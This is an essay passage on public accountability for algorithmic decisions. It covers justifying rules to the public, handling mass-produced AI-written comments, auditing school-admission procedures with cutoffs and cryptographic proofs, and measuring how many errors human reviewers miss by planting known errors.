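Most existing approaches concentrate on the first two. One is the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have to change for them to get a different result. In Pamuk's example, a child protection system tells parents what to change to keep their child, such as getting treatment or moving house. This may help the parents reach their goal, but they have to obey a system they cannot question. Another approach is to publish technical details, which mainly helps experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its system for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, but researchers still disagree about whether it is biased. Pamuk argues that county officials have never justified their choices in a public forum that the affected families could reach.

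She therefore wants officials to concentrate on the last three items and to defend them in public hearings, comment procedures and legislatures by appealing to political values such as fairness. Her strongest example is the algorithm the UK used to predict A-level grades in 2020, after cancelling the exams because of the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law, and that the public was angry about unfairness between state and private schools. Telling one student how to move up the ranking would not have addressed that unfairness.

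The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. Pamuk credits explanations of the algorithm with letting people trace the unfair pattern to particular choices. These may well have helped, but hundreds of thousands of students had just seen their own grades, and many would have protested anyway. The case also shows the drawback of justifying a system only after it has produced results.

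The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that US administrative law doesn't require an intuitive link between a system's inputs and its decisions. Pamuk replies that a system can meet this legal standard and still leave the public unable to judge it. A more serious objection is that a justification may not give people any power. Officials write it, and they have good reason to choose the values that will persuade most people. A-level students were numerous and had angry parents, whereas families under investigation by a child protection agency are few and often poor. If the standard is what the public will accept, a majority may accept a rule that treats such families badly.

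Pamuk concedes that justification works only with an engaged public and real ways to sanction officials, and she sees political accountability as a supplement to the courts. This answers part of the objection, and a public body can answer more of it by tying the justification to the procedure for objections. For the council's grant, the justification should state the goal, the groups that lose and the alternatives the council rejected, all specifically enough to dispute. "We want a fair system of support" would be too vague, because no evidence could show that it is wrong. A resident who shows that a statement in the justification is wrong should be entitled to a reply and, where the error matters, an amendment.

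### Mass-produced comments

Challengers can also damage the procedure. With a language model, one campaigner can produce thousands of comments that make the same point in different words, under real or invented names. Officials then spend their time reading repeated points and may miss a comment from a resident who has found a real mistake. If they also count the comments for and against the rule, which the US disease control agency's sorting tool makes easy, the campaigner can create the appearance of a majority.

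The best defence against mass-produced comments is to count distinct reasons instead of comments. A form can ask people for the clause they object to, their reason, an example and the change they want. Staff can then group the objections by the point they make, answer each point once and publish the groups. Ten thousand versions of an argument get the same reply as a single version, so people gain less by producing them. If the body wants to know how many people support a rule, it should run a proper survey.

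Banning comments written with AI would be a mistake, even if officials could detect them reliably, because someone who writes poorly in the official language may need a model to make a good point clearly. Checking a commenter's identity is useful when an objection depends on a personal loss, but unnecessary when the objection is that two clauses conflict.

Grouping can also hide a good objection, especially if software does the sorting. Suppose the software puts 5,000 comments in one group and staff read a random 100. If one comment in 50 makes a different point, staff have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 5,000 is different, the chance is 2%. Sampling can therefore show that a sorting tool often makes mistakes, but it won't reliably find a single misplaced objection. Officials should tell each person which group their comment is in and let them appeal if the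 published reply misses their point.

### AI-Voyager

The same technology can help people find something worth objecting to. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 3,653 documents on AI policy, including bills and city rules. Users can ask questions about one version of a bill, open the passage behind each answer, view the bill from a position such as that of a civilian or a policymaker, and draft a change. They can also upload documents from their own area.

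In a study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 spent about 55 minutes with two bills they knew little about, one on automated hiring tools and one on health chatbots. When asked what they would change, most raised practical gaps. One noticed that the chatbot bill set a 60-day retention period but did not require deletion afterwards, and asked what would happen to the data. Another found nothing in the hiring bill to ensure that employers followed it. These objections are useful because a drafter can fix the text or explain why it is sufficient.

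The participants rarely opened the citations, although having them there increased their trust in the answers. One participant described the citations as a way to cross-check the sources but admitted to not having checked any. This matters because the system found an average of 83% of the relevant passages on 356 test questions, and a missing passage may contain the exception that defeats an objection. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the passage next to each claim and asking users to confirm a key provision before they draft a change. A public body could support this by asking objectors to copy the disputed clause into the form.

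The study was small, its participants were young people who already used AI often, and it did not test the drafting tool. It also had no comparison group that read the bills without AI, so it is unclear how many of these gaps people would have found on their own. The system has no official channel to the institutions that write the laws, so no one is required to respond to the proposals users publish.

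### One objection from filing to amended rule

Suppose the council publishes its draft grant on 1 March and plans to vote in May. The grant is 600 and falls by 40 for every 100 of income above 20,000. The existing rent supplement falls by 65 for every 100 over the same range. The council has tested the grant only in isolation.

A cleaner who earns 20,000 and gets the supplement receives a notice with her results. Her employer has offered her extra hours worth 1,500 a year. With help from the free adviser, she works out that accepting them would reduce her total from 21,900 to 21,825. On 18 March she files an objection to the taper clause on the grounds of unfair burden and a better alternative. She encloses the calculation and asks the council to start the taper at 22,000, where the supplement ends.

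The clerk acknowledges the objection two days later, groups it with eleven others that make the same point, and publishes it without her name. A reviewer who did not work on the draft runs the cleaner's case with both benefits and gets the same figures. The reviewer then estimates how many others are affected. About 20 residents fall in each 100 of income in this part of the range, so about 300 earn between 20,000 and 21,500. For simplicity, suppose they all get both benefits.

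The reviewer costs the cleaner's proposal and looks for a cheaper one, assuming that nobody's income changes.

| Version | Extra cost to the council per year | What the cleaner gains by earning 1,500 more |
|---|---|---|
| Published draft | 0 | −75 |
| Start the taper at 22,000 | 240,000 | 525 |
| Start at 20,000 but withdraw only 20 per 100 | 90,000 | 225 |

On 26 April, two weeks after the deadline for objections, the council publishes its reply. It accepts the calculation and agrees that nobody should lose money by earning more. It rejects the cleaner's proposal because of the cost, adopts the slower taper instead, and names the budget that will pay the 90,000. The councillor responsible for the grant signs the reply. The cleaner still keeps only 15 of each extra 100 she earns, so she may think the council has not gone far enough. But she can see what a better result would have cost and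 who to press for it.

The amendment takes money from another budget, and the people who rely on that budget have not had a chance to object. The council therefore gives two more weeks' notice before it votes, covering only the new taper and its funding. The adopted clause reads: "For every 100 of income above 20,000, the council reduces the grant by 20." The reviewer adds the cleaner's case to the council's permanent test cases, so anyone who later changes either benefit must check that she doesn't lose money by working more.

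## Letting people verify that the promised rule was followed

Once the council has adopted the slower taper, residents need to be able to tell whether officials are applying it. With this rule, each resident can check without knowing anything about her neighbours. Someone who earns 20,500 should get a grant of 500, so if the council pays her 400, she knows that it used the old taper.

School places are harder to check because who gets into a popular school depends on other families' choices and priorities, which are usually private. Mistakes and cheating do happen. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) cites an official audit of more than 18,200 elementary admissions in Chicago for 2016–17, of which nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others broke them to admit relatives or the children of staff. In 2020 Boston wrongly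 rejected dozens of applicants to its most prestigious schools. *Transparent Matching Mechanisms* (Möller, 2025) reports that a student's tutor found the error by noticing that the student's grades didn't match the official admission scores. A similar error occurred in 2023 despite an external audit.

Tests before adoption can't prevent officials from departing from the rule, because they only show what the rule does. A reviewer should therefore also ask how people could later catch a departure, and how many people it would take.

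### The auditability index

Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, turn that last question into a number. An assignment procedure φ takes everyone's private information θ and produces an assignment φ(θ). For school places, the private information is each applicant's ranking of the schools and their priority score at each school. Suppose the authority announces a different assignment, μ. A group of applicants detects the departure if their own information and results prove that the procedure could not have given them those results, whatever the other applicants' information was. The auditability index is

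#φ = max over all θ and all μ ≠ φ(θ) of min { size of group A′ : A′ detects μ }.

Each wrong assignment has a smallest group of people who can detect it. The index is the size of the largest such group across every wrong assignment and every possible set of rankings and scores. If the index is 2, then for any error, some pair of people can prove it, though other pairs may see nothing wrong.

Grigoryan and Möller prove that the index is 2 for two well-known procedures, serial dictatorship and immediate acceptance. For a third, deferred acceptance, it equals the number of applicants.

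### One hidden error under three procedures

Suppose Amy, Ben and Cara apply to three schools with one place each.

| Applicant | Ranking | Score at Park | Score at Hill | Score at Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Park, Hill, Lake | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Ben | Hill, Park, Lake | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Cara | Lake, Park, Hill | 80 | 80 | 90 |

They all have different first choices, so all three procedures give everyone their first choice. But a clerk swaps Amy's and Ben's entries, sending Amy to Hill and Ben to Park.

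In a serial dictatorship, people choose in a fixed, published order, and each takes their favourite of the remaining places. Suppose the order is Cara, Amy, Ben, and Ben is given Park when Amy should have had it. Amy can't detect the error alone, because Cara might have taken Park. If Amy and Ben compare results, they find that Ben, who chose after Amy, has a place she wanted more than her own, which the procedure never allows. Comparing results can reveal any error this way, because the first person in the order with a wrong place can always find someone later who has the place she should have had.

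Under immediate acceptance, each school first considers the applicants who ranked it first and permanently accepts those with the highest scores. Any places left go to applicants who ranked the school second, and so on. Amy ranked Park first and Ben ranked it second, so Park should have considered Amy before Ben. Again, they can prove the error together but not alone.

Deferred acceptance also starts with everyone's first choice, but schools accept people only provisionally. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and that school can drop someone it is holding in favour of a newcomer with a higher score. The process ends when a round brings no rejections.

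Here Amy and Ben can't prove the error even together. For all they know, Cara ranked Park first and Lake second. In that case, Cara would have beaten Amy at Park, and Amy would have applied to Hill and beaten Ben. Ben would then have applied to Park and beaten Cara, who would have gone to Lake. Following the rule correctly would therefore have produced the same assignment as the clerk's mistake, and only Cara's ranking can rule this out. Amy and Cara can't prove the error without Ben, who might have ranked Park first, and Ben and Cara can't prove it without Amy, who might have ranked Hill first. In a city with 60,000 applicants, proving an error requires information from all 60,000 in the worst case.

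This matters for auditors who see only a sample. An auditor who sees a random half of the records has about a 25% chance of seeing both members of a particular pair. For the worst errors under deferred acceptance, even 99% of the records isn't enough. The index also measures how much privacy is lost, since proving an error in court may mean disclosing two people's rankings or everyone's.

Auctions show the same contrast. According to Grigoryan and Möller, the index is 2 for an auction in which the highest bidder pays their own bid. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, exposing an error can require information from every bidder. The auctioneer can overcharge the winner by inventing a second bid, which the winner can't rule out without asking all the other bidders.

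However, the index describes only the worst case. Deferred acceptance produces a stable assignment, in which nobody loses a place they wanted to someone with a lower score. If only one stable assignment exists, two people are enough to expose any error. Möller shows that no individual can detect a departure from deferred acceptance if the resulting assignment is stable, and that someone can detect any other departure. The clerk's swap is stable because Ben outscores Amy at Park and Amy outscores Ben at Hill. An error that leaves both of them worse off can therefore go unnoticed under deferred acceptance, but Amy can find out if the clerk gives her place to someone with a lower score. Most parents probably worry about the second kind of error.

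### True and false cutoffs

Hakimov and Raghavan (2025), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two doubts an applicant may have. The "verifiability problem" is whether the authority computed her result correctly. The "transparency problem" is whether it used the promised procedure at all.

Publishing cutoffs solves the first problem. A school's cutoff is the lowest score that was enough to get in. In the correct assignment, the cutoffs are 70 at Park, 70 at Hill and 90 at Lake. If the clerk makes the swap after the authority has published these figures, Amy can see that her 70 was enough for Park, which she preferred to Hill. She can now prove the error without seeing anyone else's data.

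But the authority might calculate the cutoffs from the swapped assignment, which makes all three 90. Amy's 70 now seems too low for Park and Ben's 70 too low for Hill, so nobody notices anything wrong. The authority still can't publish any figure it likes because, as Möller points out, admitted applicants can tell if their own school's cutoff is higher than their score. If the authority gave Park's cutoff as 95, Ben would know it was false because he got in with 90. In practice this protection is weaker, because people who got a place have little reason to check.

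Combining cutoffs with a procedure in which applicants name one school at a time and learn the result of each round solves the transparency problem. Hakimov, in the summary of a talk, calls such procedures "predictable". In the first round, Amy names Park, Ben names Hill and Cara names Lake. To produce the swap, the authority must reject at least one of them, because otherwise the process stops with the correct assignment. Suppose it tells Amy that Park has rejected her. It must then show Park as full, and it must also show Hill and Lake as full, because Ben and Cara applied there and would notice if it didn't. Amy therefore sees three places taken by others, although only two other people applied.

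Spotting a false result in a large city would take more than a simple count, but Hakimov and Raghavan prove that no departure from the promised rule can go undetected if the authority uses both methods. The drawback is that families have to respond several times instead of submitting one list.

Hakimov and Raghavan also ran a laboratory experiment that measured how well participants could use the feedback to verify their own match under several versions of deferred acceptance. They report that the results strongly support both remedies. The experiment is evidence that people can use this kind of feedback, but parents also have to know that they can check their match and think it is worth the effort.

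### How New York parents caught a departure

New York City uses deferred acceptance to assign about 150,000 students a year, with random lottery numbers to break ties. Marian, in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, describes how parents investigated the process. The education department at first refused to give families their lottery numbers, saying the numbers were long strings of digits and letters that families couldn't understand. Parents got their numbers by filing requests under the state's freedom of information law.

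The first two characters of a student's lottery number were enough to show where the student stood in the lottery. Marian asked parents to share these characters, the school their child got and the schools they had ranked higher. Each school's cutoff lay between the worst number that got an offer and the best one that didn't. At Beacon High School, a student with a perfect assessment score and a number beginning "6f" got no offer, although that number is better than more than half of all numbers.

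Parents also caught the department breaking its own published policy. The department had promised on its website to give each student a new random number for every waiting list. Parents compared their waiting-list numbers and began to suspect that it hadn't, and in July 2022 the department confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools. Students with bad numbers in the main round therefore kept them on those schools' waiting lists. Marian thinks this may have been an oversight.

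A city should not rely on parents to do this work. Only 9% of the applicants in the 2023 survey were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of all applicants, and the responses covered only 100 of roughly 436 high schools. Comparing numbers can also cause false alarms, because a small group of friends may all have bad ones by chance. The department could have helped by publishing the cutoffs, but it rejected a request for them because it had no compilation of them. Marian finds this worrying, since the department would need the cutoffs to check its own results.

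### Reserved places in Chinese high schools

Cutoffs are harder to use when a school reserves some places for a particular group. In 2025 a family in Shenzhen reportedly discovered that an ineligible student from their daughter's middle school had received a reserved high school place they believed should have been hers. Hu and Zhang (2026) use this case to introduce *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, a study of how students can check how such places were assigned.

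China's central government requires cities to divide a large share of high school places, typically at least half, among middle schools in proportion to their enrolment. Each high school then has one cutoff for its open places and another for each middle school's reserved places. A student whose score meets both the open cutoff and her middle school's cutoff can't tell which kind of place she should get unless the city has announced which kind it considers first.

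The order can also determine who gets in. Suppose a high school has two open places and one place reserved for East Middle School.

| Applicant | Middle school | Score | Open places first | Reserved place first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | East | 95 | Open place | Reserved place |
| Wu | West | 90 | Open place | Open place |
| Zhao | West | 85 | No place | Open place |
| Gao | East | 80 | Reserved place | No place |
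| **Cutoffs** | | | Open 90, reserved 80 | Open 85, reserved 95 |

Suppose the city promises to fill open places first but fills the reserved place first. Gao loses his place but can't tell that anything is wrong, because his score of 80 is below both published cutoffs. Lin can tell, because her score of 95 meets the open cutoff but the city recorded her as taking the reserved place. She gets in either way, so she has no personal reason to complain. The city should therefore tell every student which kind of place they have and how to check it, and ask successful applicants as well as rejected ones to report discrepancies.

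Hu and Zhang compiled the procedures of 35 major Chinese cities and found a wide variety, which officials rarely justified. Many cities assign open and reserved places in separate stages, so students can tell which kind they have from the stage in which they got in. However, students may then have to choose between accepting a safe place in the first stage and waiting for a better one in the second. Hu and Zhang looked for procedures that assign both kinds at once, give students no reason to misstate their preferences, and let them check their own result. They found essentially two, one that fills open places first and one that fills reserved places first. They recommend the former, because reserved places then go only to students who could not have got in without them. Their analysis assumes that the published cutoffs are true, so a city that adopts either procedure still needs a safeguard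 against false ones.

### Short justifications for collective choices

When people vote on a proposal, the authority can justify the result with the smallest set of votes that guarantees it regardless of the others. If 60 of 100 residents vote for a plan and 40 against, any 51 of the votes in favour prove that it passed. In a yes-or-no vote, such a set of voters is also the smallest group that could expose a false result.

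Close results need longer justifications. Suppose three plans get 40, 35 and 25 votes, and the plan with the most votes wins. The shortest justification must show 82 of the 100 votes: all 40 for the winner and 21 for each of the other plans. The remaining 18 votes could raise either rival to at most 39. If the justification showed fewer votes, a rival could still have tied or won.

A list of comparisons between plans can be much shorter than a full count. San Francisco school district staff narrowed the options for school zones to about 25 maps, which makes 300 pairs. If residents ranked all 25 maps and a majority preferred one map to each of the others, the district could prove this with 24 comparisons. If every map lost to at least one other, the district could prove that there was no such winner with 25 comparisons, one defeat for each map. A resident could read either list in a few minutes,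 but would still need evidence that the votes behind it were genuine.

### Proving that the rule was followed without revealing the data

Cryptography offers a way to check a result without asking applicants to pool their information. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using it for automated decisions by public bodies. For school places, it could work like this:

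1. Before applications open, the authority writes the rule as a program. It combines the program with a long random number and runs both through a public function that produces a short fingerprint, which it publishes. This is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the program from the fingerprint, and the authority can't in practice find a different program that has the same one.
2. The authority publishes a fingerprint of each applicant's record in the same way. It gives Amy her own record and random number, so she can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it covers her real ranking and scores.
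3. After the deadline, the authority holds a public draw to break ties. This prevents it from trying many draws in private and keeping the one it likes.
4. The authority runs the program and publishes a zero-knowledge proof with the results. This is a mathematical proof that the results come from the committed program and records, which anyone can check without seeing the records.

If the clerk swaps Amy and Ben, the authority can't produce a valid proof, because the program sends Amy to Park. A single applicant or journalist can therefore catch an error that would otherwise take everyone's information to detect. Grigoryan and Möller say their index is meant for situations where such methods are unavailable or impractical.

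The method has gaps. The authority could add invented applicants, so someone independent should check that the number of records matches the number of real applicants. It could also alter the record of an applicant who never checks her fingerprint. Few parents could check the proof themselves, but they could rely on any competent outsider who did.

A public authority usually has no good reason to keep the rule secret, so it should publish the program and hide only the personal data. If the rule is a neural network, a commitment can prove that the authority used the same network for everyone, even if nobody understands how the network works. The commitment would also reveal whether an authority that claimed to apply a distilled rule had run the original planner instead.

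### Correct procedures with bad results

None of these methods shows that the rule is good. Robodebt could have passed every check in this section because its software consistently applied an unlawful method.

A sound rule can also produce a wrong result from false information. Suppose Cara ranks Park first and Lake second, and 20 of her 80 points at Park come from a false claim that her brother goes there. Deferred acceptance sends Amy to Hill, Ben to Park and Cara to Lake. With her true score of 60, Cara would have lost to Amy at Park and still gone to Lake, but Amy and Ben would both have got their first choices. The authority followed its procedure, and an official who checked only the claims that earned people their final places would miss Cara's false claim because she was placed at Lake, not Park.

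In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) propose checking a claim only when it could change which applicants a school is holding at that moment. They prove that this gives the same final assignment as checking every claim. In their baseline simulation, it took about one check per student, and 76.3% fewer checks than verifying every claim.

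### Easy auditing and other aims

Immediate acceptance is much easier to audit than deferred acceptance, but applicants can do worse under it by ranking their choices honestly. Suppose Amy and Ben both rank Park first, Cara ranks Hill first, and Park accepts Ben. By then Hill has permanently accepted Cara, so Amy ends up at Lake, although she has 90 points at Hill and Cara has 80. Amy would have got Hill if she had falsely ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance she could have ranked Park first and still got Hill, because Hill would have dropped Cara when Amy applied.

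Many US districts have switched to deferred acceptance since the early 2000s, probably because it doesn't require families to rank schools strategically. Others, such as Seattle and Miami-Dade, still use immediate acceptance. Some applicants may find immediate acceptance fairer. *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) found that it improved perceived fairness in a laboratory experiment.

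A serial dictatorship is easy to audit and gives people no reason to lie, but it uses the same order for every school, so one school can't give priority to children who live nearby while another favours those with a sibling there. Möller proves that this trade-off is hard to avoid. He considers procedures that give people no reason to lie about their rankings and always produce either a stable assignment or an efficient one, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Individuals can detect every departure from such a procedure only if it works like a dictatorship, with people choosing one after another.

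Deferred acceptance is easier to verify than some of its rivals. One rival, top trading cycles, lets applicants trade their priorities at different schools, and Möller shows that an authority can secretly replace its efficient result with an inefficient one. Boston chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles in 2005, partly because the "behind-the-scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles made the process less transparent.

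On balance, a district should not give up deferred acceptance just because the procedure has a high auditability index. The index measures how hard it is for people with partial information to find an error, but an independent auditor with every record can rerun the procedure and compare the results. The district should also publish cutoffs, so that applicants don't have to rely on the auditor alone.

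The district should also decide in advance what to do if someone finds an error after families have received their offers. *Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance* (Gale, Marian and Pennock, 2024) lists several possible aims, including making the assignment stable again, not directly harming anyone, and placing the extra burden on the schools that made the mistake. In Amy and Ben's case, the district can swap them back, and both will be better off. But if a school has offered its last place to the wrong person, the district has to withdraw that offer, create an extra place or leave the rightful applicant without one.

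## Finding out how much the reviewers miss

An auditor who has every record can rerun a school assignment and see whether the authority followed its rule. It is harder to check the people who reviewed the rule before it was adopted, because nobody has a complete list of the errors they should have found. If a file records only that someone approved a draft, nobody can tell whether that person reviewed it carefully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do scientific research.

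### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments let officials use algorithms on the condition that a human oversees the results. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this kind. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The rest emphasise human discretion or require the oversight to be "meaningful". His argument against them has five steps:

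1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong recommendations and override good ones. In several parts of the US, for example, judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release.
3. The usual remedies do little. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces deference without eliminating it.
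4. The human still makes the system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the desk instead of the leaders who chose the system.

Green illustrates the last step with a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

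Green would put the burden of proof on the institution instead. Before an agency used an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to write a report justifying the use of one at all and giving experimental evidence that the planned oversight works. The experiments would first involve laypeople in a laboratory, then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight afterwards. Green thinks everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work until the agency produces such evidence.

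He is writing about officials who check one decision at a time, such as a judge with a defendant's risk score, so not all of this applies to proposed rules. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. But some checks on a rule are much easier than drafting it. Finding a good school timetable takes a powerful program, but any parent can see that a timetable starts a six-year-old's day at 7:15. It is much harder to tell whether a better timetable exists.

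Green's point about false security applies fully. Kingsland's city manager could say that every ordinance gets human review, even though some texts went on the council's agenda after a three-minute chatbot session. Green's remedy has the same weakness, because it also ends with people approving a document. A council that passes an ordinance without knowing who drafted it could also approve a justification report without checking it.

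### The case for keeping human reviewers

Human review sometimes works very well. *For the record*, an article on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that review by clinicians cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians had been in the room and knew what the patient said, and few reviewers of a regulation have a comparable advantage.

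Experiments that show deference to automated advice may exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people deferring too much and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence of deference was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job.

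Another reason to keep human reviewers is responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that others can attribute responsibility for a system's behaviour only if they can trace that behaviour to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who had no time to read the draft wouldn't meet that condition.

The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to humans. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. This doesn't justify removing people from rulemaking because, unlike a diagnosis, the choice of whether a later school start is worth 20 more buses has no right answer. People have to make that choice even if an AI system is better at finding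 mistakes in the arithmetic.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Expertise reduces deference but doesn't prevent it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 sets of breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

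Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

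When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation supported the system kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some of the questions may have been harder. Still, a draft regulation can contain hundreds of citations, and a reviewer who finds that the first few look relevant may stop questioning the rest.

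Two studies from 2025 tested how well people check AI output when that is their only task. In one, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages that an AI system had drafted to patients, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, PcMED Project's summary of work by Biro and colleagues. The medical reference service epocrates adds that 13 to 15 of the participants missed each error. The messages were short and on the doctors' own subject, so errors in a long regulation are unlikely to be easier to catch.

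In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

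The last row is the most relevant to policy proposals, whose worst mistakes tend to concern meaning. The Robodebt calculation, for example, contained no wrong digits. Beck and colleagues also found that people who distrusted AI were more accurate, although they rejected more correct figures too. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only £0.75.

The size of the problem therefore varies a great deal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says it seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. None of these experiments used a draft regulation, so an office can't look up its own reviewers' catch rate in the literature.

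### Whether a clearer model helps people spot its errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find more mistakes in a rule they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight.

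People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this overestimate than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with prices typical of the whole US had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

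Later work suggests that explanations don't fully solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Distilled rules are still useful, because people need a readable rule to work out how it affects them, and the two-feature formula helped with that. But reviewers who can read a rule may still miss its mistakes, so an institution should also give them unusual cases, such as the free rider whose offer falls below one flower in the common-pool game.

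### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. Any office can test its reviewers by having someone outside the review team put known errors into a copy of the draft, keep a sealed list of them, and later compare the list with what the reviewers reported.

Suppose this person plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 12. Their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 9 real errors, and they catch real errors at the same rate, the draft contained about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, so about 6 remain. In general,

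errors remaining ≈ r × (P/p − 1),

where P is the number of planted errors, p is the number of those that the reviewers found, and r is the number of real errors they found.

The estimate depends on several assumptions.

**The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.** This assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose an office plants only wrong digits and its reviewers catch 82% of them, as in the emissions study. From the 9 real errors the reviewers found, the office would estimate that about 2 remain. But if the real errors are mistakes of meaning, which people caught 31% of the time, about 20 remain.

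Planting errors in drafts is a fair test of how much reviewers miss only if they read those drafts as they would any other. People who know that a particular draft is a test will read it more carefully, so the office should tell its reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, but not which drafts contain them.

The estimate assumes that every error the reviewers report is real. If 3 of the 9 turn out to be false alarms, the estimated number of missed errors falls from 6 to 4, so somebody has to confirm each reported error.

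**There are enough planted errors.** Catching 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would leave between 3 and 14 real errors undetected. Combining results from five drafts gives a much better estimate than testing one.

Sorting the errors by type helps with the first problem. In this invented example, the totals are the same as before.

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Catch rate | Real errors found | Real errors remaining |
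|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 10 | 9 | 90% | 6 | about 1 |
| Missing provisions | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 | about 7 |

The estimate is now 8 instead of 6, and the office knows that it should look for what the draft leaves out.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers useful patterns for planted errors. It changes a figure in the summary to contradict the results, strengthens a claim beyond its evidence, or reverses a conclusion while leaving the supporting statements intact. For the council's grant, someone could change the taper in the summary from 20 to 40, write that no resident will lose money when the tests show that some will, and delete the sentence defining whose income counts.

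Errors subtle enough to test reviewers are hard to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was too easy to be useful, and he got subtle errors only when he began deleting text as well as changing it.

The office must run the test on a separate copy and check every item on the sealed list before anything is published, or a false figure from the test could end up in law. It should also not use the scores to punish individual reviewers, because that would give them a reason to find out where the errors are.

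### Organising the review

With a measured catch rate, an office can try different ways of working and keep those that raise it.

The simplest change is to divide the work. One reviewer checks the figures, another the legal text, another the effects on each group, and another looks only for omissions. This makes sense because people who are good at finding one kind of error may be poor at finding another. But somebody still has to read the whole proposal, because some faults appear only when its parts are combined. The council's two tapers were each harmless alone, so reviewers who each checked one benefit would have approved both.

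Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,000 words in the 12 minutes that DOGE proposed for reviewing each repeal. At that speed, a 200-page preamble with 300 words a page takes four hours to read once, without checking any sources. An office can set a minimum review time based on the length of the text and the number of claims to check. But time alone is not enough. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time taken and accuracy, although slower people did somewhat better once the analysis allowed for other differences.

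Before they see the draft, reviewers could write down what the rule should achieve, who might lose from it, and the right result for each of five people described to them. The apartment experiment supports this, as does *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), in which doctors were more open to wrong suggestions that came early. This is only a partial defence, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had all recorded their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones.

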